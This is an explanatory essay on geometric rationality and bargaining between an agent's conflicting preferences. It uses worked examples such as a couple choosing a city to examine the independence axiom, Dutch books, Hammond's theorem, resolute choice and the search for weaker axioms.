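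Kaczmarek and colleagues also suggest that the scope of a bargain should be the plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny can decide about the killing and the money together, so she should treat them as one problem, but nobody can decide on a fully detailed plan for the rest of their life. By this standard, Garrabrant's agent could make the single bargain before it learned which world it was in. Once it knew it was in world 5, it could decide only how to spend its time there, and it would play for a third of that time.

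A commenter on Garrabrant's post who brought up Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper worried that a wide bargain might depend too much on the agent's prior probabilities. The bargain does depend on them, as an example shows. When the worlds are equally likely, average control is 3, and the agent plays 100% of the time in world 1 and 20% of the time in world 5. If world 1 instead has a probability of 60% and the others 10% each, average control falls to 2, and the agent plays 67% of the time in world 1 and 13% in world 5. To apply the method, a person would have to estimate how much control they have compared with the average over all the situations they might have been in.

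### What holds the parts to the deal?

The part that wants to play in world 5 could get 33% of the time by insisting on a new bargain, and the parts in the other worlds can't stop it. Suppose we extend the model from possible worlds to the future selves of one person, which Garrabrant's post does not do. The five worlds become Monday to Friday, and the desire to play concerns only the current day.

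If the person's control rises from 1 on Monday to 5 on Friday, the deal is to play all Monday and work 80% of Friday. But playing earlier in the week doesn't satisfy the desire to play on Thursday or Friday. If the person goes back to playing a third of the time on those two days, the world-saving score for the week is 9, compared with 10 if they had worked two thirds of every day.

If control falls during the week instead, the world-saving part gets its benefits first. It can then raise its score to 11 by refusing the extra play on Thursday and Friday. Whichever side gets its share of the deal later can be exploited.

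Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, asks what could make such agreements binding. Influenced by Garrabrant's sequence, he models an agent's goals as parts that bargain as the agent develops. He expects later versions of an agent to face heavy pressure to break commitments made by earlier ones, especially if the earlier versions were badly mistaken and the commitments have become burdensome. The earlier versions usually wouldn't be smart enough to predict whether later ones would keep the commitments, so they couldn't make their cooperation depend on it.

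Ngo thinks an argument from symmetry might still work. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has to ask what will stop its future self from breaking the commitments it makes now. Since all of these selves benefit from self-trust, many agents might settle on keeping commitments. He calls the idea speculative, and a central aim of his research is to find out whether it holds. The argument is weaker on Friday, when the model has no later self. It is weaker still between worlds, because a version in world 1 can't respond to what a version in world 5 does.

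Ngo also gives a reason for respecting the wishes of past selves that doesn't depend on reciprocity. He says he respects the wishes of his younger selves, which is usually easy because he now knows more and has more resources. He interprets updateless decision theory as advice to respect one's past selves, including hypothetical ones that never existed. Garrabrant's agent needs the advice to cover hypothetical selves, because in world 5 it keeps a bargain that its parts would have made before it knew its world, whether or not they ever made it. Keeping that bargain isn't easy, either, since the desire to play gives up two fifths of the time it could get from a new one.

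Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, takes the opposite view of deals based on outdated information. In his example, a person gives equal credence to two moral theories, which share a budget, and there is a 20% chance that a second budget will arrive later. One theory regards a possible use of the second budget as a disaster, so it gives up its share of the first in return for a promise to limit that use to about 25 units out of 100. The second budget then arrives. If the theories had known it would, they would have set the limit at about 45 units. Lloyd argues that the person should now adopt that higher limit, because nobody should be governed by "the dead hand of her past evidence". He would also recalculate the terms if the person's credence in the theories changed.

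Under this rule, Garrabrant's agent in world 5 would work out what its parts would have agreed to if they had always known they were in that world. It would then play for a third of its time.

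## Whether an agent that bargains this way is incoherent

When an agent keeps to the single bargain, its preferences in world 5 depend on worlds it knows it isn't in. The independence axiom rules this out, and according to a standard argument, a trader can take money from anyone who violates the axiom. Garrabrant answered that argument on 27 November 2022, the day after "Respecting your Local Preferences", in a post called *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. He agrees that his agents violate the axiom, but he rejects the axiom itself.

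He offers a definition for the purposes of that post. Take a probability distribution P over utility functions whose values lie between 0 and 1. To score a lottery L, work out the ordinary expected value of each utility function U over the lottery's outcomes O, then take the geometric expectation G of the results under P:

score(L) = G over U from P of [E over O from L of U(O)]

A geometrically rational agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher score. An expected utility maximiser also fits the definition, because P can give all its probability to one function. When P covers several functions, the agent sometimes prefers a lottery to every outcome the lottery could produce, which an expected utility maximiser never does.

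### A couple choosing where to live

In Garrabrant's example, the agent is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California and estimates an 80% chance of an offer. California would suit him far better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since Bob does so well in the 80% of cases where he gets it.

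Garrabrant gives no numbers, but equal weights and the following utilities fit his story. Alice gets 1 from Atlanta and 0.4 from either Boston or California. Bob gets 0.1 from Atlanta, 0.4 from Boston and 1 from California. Because the weights are equal, the product of the two expected utilities ranks plans in the same order as their geometric mean.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
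| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.426 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |

Without California, choosing Boston over Atlanta quadruples Bob's utility and cuts Alice's by 60%. With an 80% chance of California, the same change raises Bob's expected utility by only 7% and cuts Alice's by 23%. The two fallbacks tie when the chance of California is 1/9. Under the independence axiom, that chance should not affect the choice between them, because it is the same in both plans.

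The couple would also like to draw lots. If California is impossible, a one-in-three chance of Atlanta and a two-in-three chance of Boston give Alice 0.6 and Bob 0.3. The product is 0.18, higher than for either city.

### The Dutch book and the updateless reply

A Dutch book is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Suppose the couple's plan is California if possible and otherwise Boston. A trader charges a small fee to change the fallback to Atlanta, and they pay because 0.426 is more than 0.352. If no offer comes, the trader charges another fee to change Atlanta back to Boston, and they pay again because 0.16 is more than 0.10. They are then back to their original plan and have paid two fees. If the offer does come, they have paid one fee to change a fallback they don't use.

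Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the second trade. They are content with Atlanta because Bob's preferences are satisfied so well in the worlds where he gets the job. They would have paid for Boston only if California had never been possible. Even a couple that had never discussed a fallback could ask which one they would have chosen in advance and follow it.

One reader was puzzled that the couple could prefer Boston to Atlanta and still refuse to switch. Garrabrant answered that a plan with a good chance of California is fair to Bob even if the fallback is Atlanta, whereas simply choosing Atlanta is not. On this view, the couple would prefer Boston only if they had never had the chance of California.

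*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that this reply requires the agent to keep track of the plan it is carrying out, and calls the result "either intractable or non-Markovian". A Markovian agent decides from its present situation alone. Here the couple must remember whether the chance of California was above 1/9, even after California is no longer possible.

Garrabrant describes the couple's desire for fairness as nonlocal. His example also depends on Bob's preferences being nonlocal, since a good life in California has to make up for a poor one in Atlanta. If Bob cared only about the world he is in, a good life in California would not compensate him for a poor one in Atlanta, just as video games in another world do not satisfy the desire to play in this one. If both spouses' desires are local and each spouse has a separate part for each world, the bargain splits into a separate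 one for each world, and the couple chooses Boston over Atlanta whatever the chance of California. The five-world agent violates independence only because its desire to save the world is nonlocal.

### Hammond's theorem and resolute choice

The economist Peter Hammond turned the case for independence into a theorem about decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events in sequence. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derives the axiom from conditions on how an agent behaves in such trees. Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language summary under the same title, which the AI model Claude wrote and Hammond called very good. Three of its five premises are enough for independence:

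- Only the consequences within reach matter. If two trees offer the same ones, the agent ends up with the same ones in both.
- At every choice, the agent acts as if the remaining part of the tree were the whole problem.
- The agent's rule covers every finite tree.

The couple's case shows why an agent that violates independence cannot satisfy both of the first two premises. Under the first, it makes no difference whether they choose their fallback today or wait for news of the job, and today they would choose Atlanta. Under the second, once the job has fallen through, they must choose as if Atlanta and Boston had always been the only options, so they choose Boston. The same conflict arises whenever adding the same chance of a third option to both choices reverses a preference. If small changes in the odds also never cause sudden changes in what is acceptable, an agent that satisfies the first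 two premises must maximise expected utility.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post by Ihor Kendiukhov, presents the theorem as resting on two habits: keeping to one's plans, and judging each choice only by what is still possible. (Kendiukhov calls the second habit "consequentialism", which is Hammond's word for the first premise above.) The Dutch book works only on an agent that abandons its plan halfway, so an agent with the first habit but not the second can violate independence safely.

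The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute couple picks the best plan for the whole tree and carries it out, so it gets 0.426. A myopic couple picks the same plan and then pays to leave it. A sophisticated couple foresees that it would switch to Boston, so it plans on Boston from the start and gets 0.352. Kendiukhov first wrote that sophisticated agents are also safe from exploitation, but added a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected. A sophisticated couple would pay someone to remove the option of Boston so that it could carry out the best plan, which a resolute couple does without paying.

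The reply to Hammond appeared in economics before Garrabrant's post. Mark Machina argued that judging choices only by what is still possible amounts to applying the independence axiom to choices over time, so anyone who rejects the axiom will also reject this way of judging choices. Gul and Lantto find this version of the reply quite compelling in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990).

Thornley also raised a dilemma from *Money-Pump Arguments*, in which Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory. When it is time to move to Atlanta, either the couple still prefers Boston and acts against its own preference, or it has come to prefer Atlanta and so has given up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. Kendiukhov replies that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events and never change them. That fits Garrabrant's couple, who rank complete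 plans the same way before and after the bad news. But the dilemma remains for someone who actually wants Boston once the job is gone.

An argument in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025) could explain why such a person would want to stick to the plan. They argue that when a coin toss decides which of two people gets a good, a chance of getting it can be worth something in itself, and whoever ignores the result takes that chance back. This also explains why one shouldn't toss again after heads, since doing so would give the person who loses on heads a three-quarters chance overall. If Alice and Bob drew lots again whenever the first draw came up Atlanta, the chance of Atlanta would fall from 1/3 to 1/9 and the product from 0.18 to 0.171.

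Experimental subjects often do take the chance back. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked people to divide ten blue lottery tickets between two equally deserving households, one of which, household A, already held ten red tickets. They most commonly gave all ten to household B, which evened the odds. After learning that the winning ticket was blue, they split the blue tickets equally, which raised A's overall chance of winning to 75%. Many planned this reversal when asked to decide in advance, so Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for the simple rule of treating people equally at each moment. Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for people to treat their own conflicting preferences as the couple does. These subjects mostly didn't follow the couple's policy, though they were dividing a prize between other people.

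Garrabrant also has an argument against the axiom that doesn't rely on fairness. In a comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he wrote that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it has ruled them out. He thinks that an agent that examines and endorses its own way of deciding will keep caring about them. But an updateless agent can still maximise expected utility, by choosing the policy with the highest expected utility and sticking to it. Being updateless makes it safe for an agent to violate independence but doesn't give it a reason to, so the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as fairness between the parts. Garrabrant himself concludes only that a utility function is unnecessary, not that having one is a mistake.

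### Could one utility function or a side payment do the same job?

A commenter on Garrabrant's post proposed describing the couple by one utility function that depends on whether Bob got the job offer. To match the couple's plan, the function must rank Atlanta above Boston when no offer came. But if the chance of an offer had been only 5%, the couple would have chosen Boston in the same circumstances, so the function would have to change with the offer's probability.

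One could go further and make that probability part of the outcome, so that Atlanta after a good chance of California counts as a different outcome from Atlanta after a poor one. Thornley similarly says that getting nothing and feeling disappointed is a different outcome from just getting nothing. Hammond's framework requires this, since anything that ought to affect a decision has to count as a consequence. Kendiukhov objects that no behaviour could then violate the axiom, so the axiom could never show that anyone was irrational. If the objection is right, the couple can call itself an expected utility maximiser, but we can't predict anything about what it will do from that description.

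Another commenter argued that the couple's plan is wasteful. Bob could promise to pay Alice more than enough to make up for Boston if the job falls through, and both would be better off. Garrabrant agreed that if the couple can transfer utility at a fixed exchange rate, they should maximise the sum and settle up afterwards. If one unit of Bob's utility is worth k of Alice's, Atlanta is worth 1 + 0.1k and Boston 0.4 + 0.4k. Boston is better whenever k is above 2, however likely California is, so the violation disappears. Garrabrant had chosen a large decision so that readers wouldn't assume compensation was possible. Compensation is even harder for a desire to play in world 5, because only time in world 5 can satisfy it.

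Garrabrant also told this commenter that he was describing the couple's preferences, and asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't. The commenter replied that a couple has a decision rule, which by Harsanyi's theorem behaves like an individual's preferences only if it maximises a weighted sum. This question matters for the agent in the five worlds, which is one person with several desires. If a person's preferences are a settlement between parts, one can't assume that they satisfy the axioms and then use Harsanyi's theorem to show that the settlement must be a weighted sum.

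### Sequences of choices that are worse for everyone

The logarithm of the couple's score is half the sum of the logarithms of their expected utilities. Philosophers call this form ex-ante prioritarianism, which takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that gives more weight to gains by the worse off, and adds up the results. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that following such a view can lead to a series of choices that lowers everyone's expected well-being.

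In a version with numbers made up for the couple, a coin toss determines which of two choices they face. Going up always gives each spouse 1. Going down gives Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5 after heads, and the reverse after tails. Once the coin has landed, the product of their payoffs is 1 for going up and 0.85 for going down, so they go up in both cases. But before the toss, each would expect 1.1 from always going down, compared with 1 from always going up.

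This is an objection to any agent that treats each choice as if nothing had come before it. Garrabrant's agent avoids it by planning before the toss: it gives going down a score of 1.21, and goes down. The objection does apply to an agent that makes a new bargain in each world. In the pooled model, separate bargains give a world-saving score of 10 and total play of 1.67, while a single bargain does better on both, with 12 and 2. When the desire to play is local, the single bargain leaves the game-playing parts in worlds 4 and 5 worse off. It is then not an improvement for everyone, so Gustafsson's principle doesn't rule out separate bargains.

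Gustafsson objects that a resolute prioritarian has to judge plans from some privileged point in the past, and any choice of point seems arbitrary. If each person's point is the first choice they ever faced, two people can still jointly carry out a plan that is worse for both. If everyone's point is the beginning of time, the prioritarian has to assign expectations to people who might never have existed. The agent in the five worlds has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which worlds were still possible when the bargain took place.

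The other fault is that a resolute agent will knowingly favour the better off. Without the job, Alice and Bob could have 0.4 each in Boston, but they go to Atlanta, where Alice has 1 and Bob 0.1. Gustafsson thinks that by then the earlier expectations shouldn't count. Favouring the better off is damaging for a theory meant to help the worse off, but less so for a bargain, since people who make a fair bet accept that one of them will lose. Still, it is hard on Bob if he never actually made the bet and only would have made it.

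### How far the five-world agent is from an ordinary one

The five-world agent maximises the logarithm of its Nash product,

(2/3) ln S + (1/15)[ln(1 − p₁) + … + ln(1 − p₅)]

where S is the world-saving score. The first term ties the worlds together, because the value of more work in one world depends on how much the agent does in the others. At the solution S is 10, and a small increase in S raises the first term by 1/15 per point. If we replace the curve by a straight line with that slope and multiply everything by 15, we get a different agent, which maximises the sum over the worlds of

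i·pᵢ + ln(1 − pᵢ)

This agent has an ordinary utility function for each world and adds up the results, so it satisfies independence. An extra hour of work in world i adds i to its utility there, and an hour less of play subtracts 1/(1 − pᵢ). These amounts are equal when the agent plays for 1/i of the time. This is also the bargainer's policy, so the two agents behave identically in the five worlds.

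The two agents can behave differently when the set of worlds changes. Suppose both learn, before settling on a policy, that world 1 is impossible. The bargainer's four remaining game-playing parts now share the weight of 1/3, so each has 1/12 instead of 1/15. Average control rises from 3 to 3.5, and the bargainer's playing time in world 5 rises from 20% to 23.3%. The ordinary agent still plays for 20%. If the news arrives after the bargain, a resolute bargainer also stays at 20%, but only because it holds itself to the earlier deal. The ordinary agent can recalculate its policy at any time and get the same answer.

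With many worlds, the gap is usually small. If there are a thousand worlds, 200 at each of the five levels of control, ruling out one of the least influential raises play at the highest level from 20% to 20.01%. Ruling out all 200 raises it to 23.3% again. Garrabrant discusses the general point in the last post of his sequence. Someone who affects only one of very many worlds moves along such a short stretch of the logarithm that it is almost straight, so they act much like an ordinary maximiser. He answers that if agents in the other worlds reason the same way, one's choice affects many worlds together.

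### The search for weaker axioms

The VNM theorem gives a short list of conditions that all and only expected utility maximisers satisfy. Garrabrant's agents lack such a list, and in April 2023 he asked for help with one in a post called *Concave Utility Question*. He kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaced independence with two weaker conditions: a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two, and if A is better than B, mixing any amount of A into B improves on B. Alice and Bob satisfy all five conditions.

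Garrabrant hoped these conditions would yield a concave score, meaning that a mixture always scores at least the average of its ingredients' scores. The geometric expectation has this property. A commenter proved that with finitely many outcomes, the first four conditions yield a quasi-concave score, which guarantees only that a mixture scores at least as high as its worse ingredient.

All five together still don't guarantee a concave one. The counterexample uses lotteries between two outcomes, where x is the probability of one of them:

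u(x) = 1/2 − (x − 1/3)³(x − 2/3)

This score rises to a single peak at x = 7/12 and then falls, so the ranking it produces meets every condition. But the curve is flat at x = 1/3 and then climbs again, which a concave curve can't do before its peak. Removing the flat spot by rescaling the scores requires a rescaling that is infinitely steep at a score of 1/2. The curve falls through that score again at x = 2/3, where the rescaling makes it drop vertically and then level out, which a concave curve can't do either. The thread ended without a set of axioms that yields a concave score, and with doubts that any simple set could, because concavity depends on the sizes of the differences between scores and a ranking of lotteries gives only their order.
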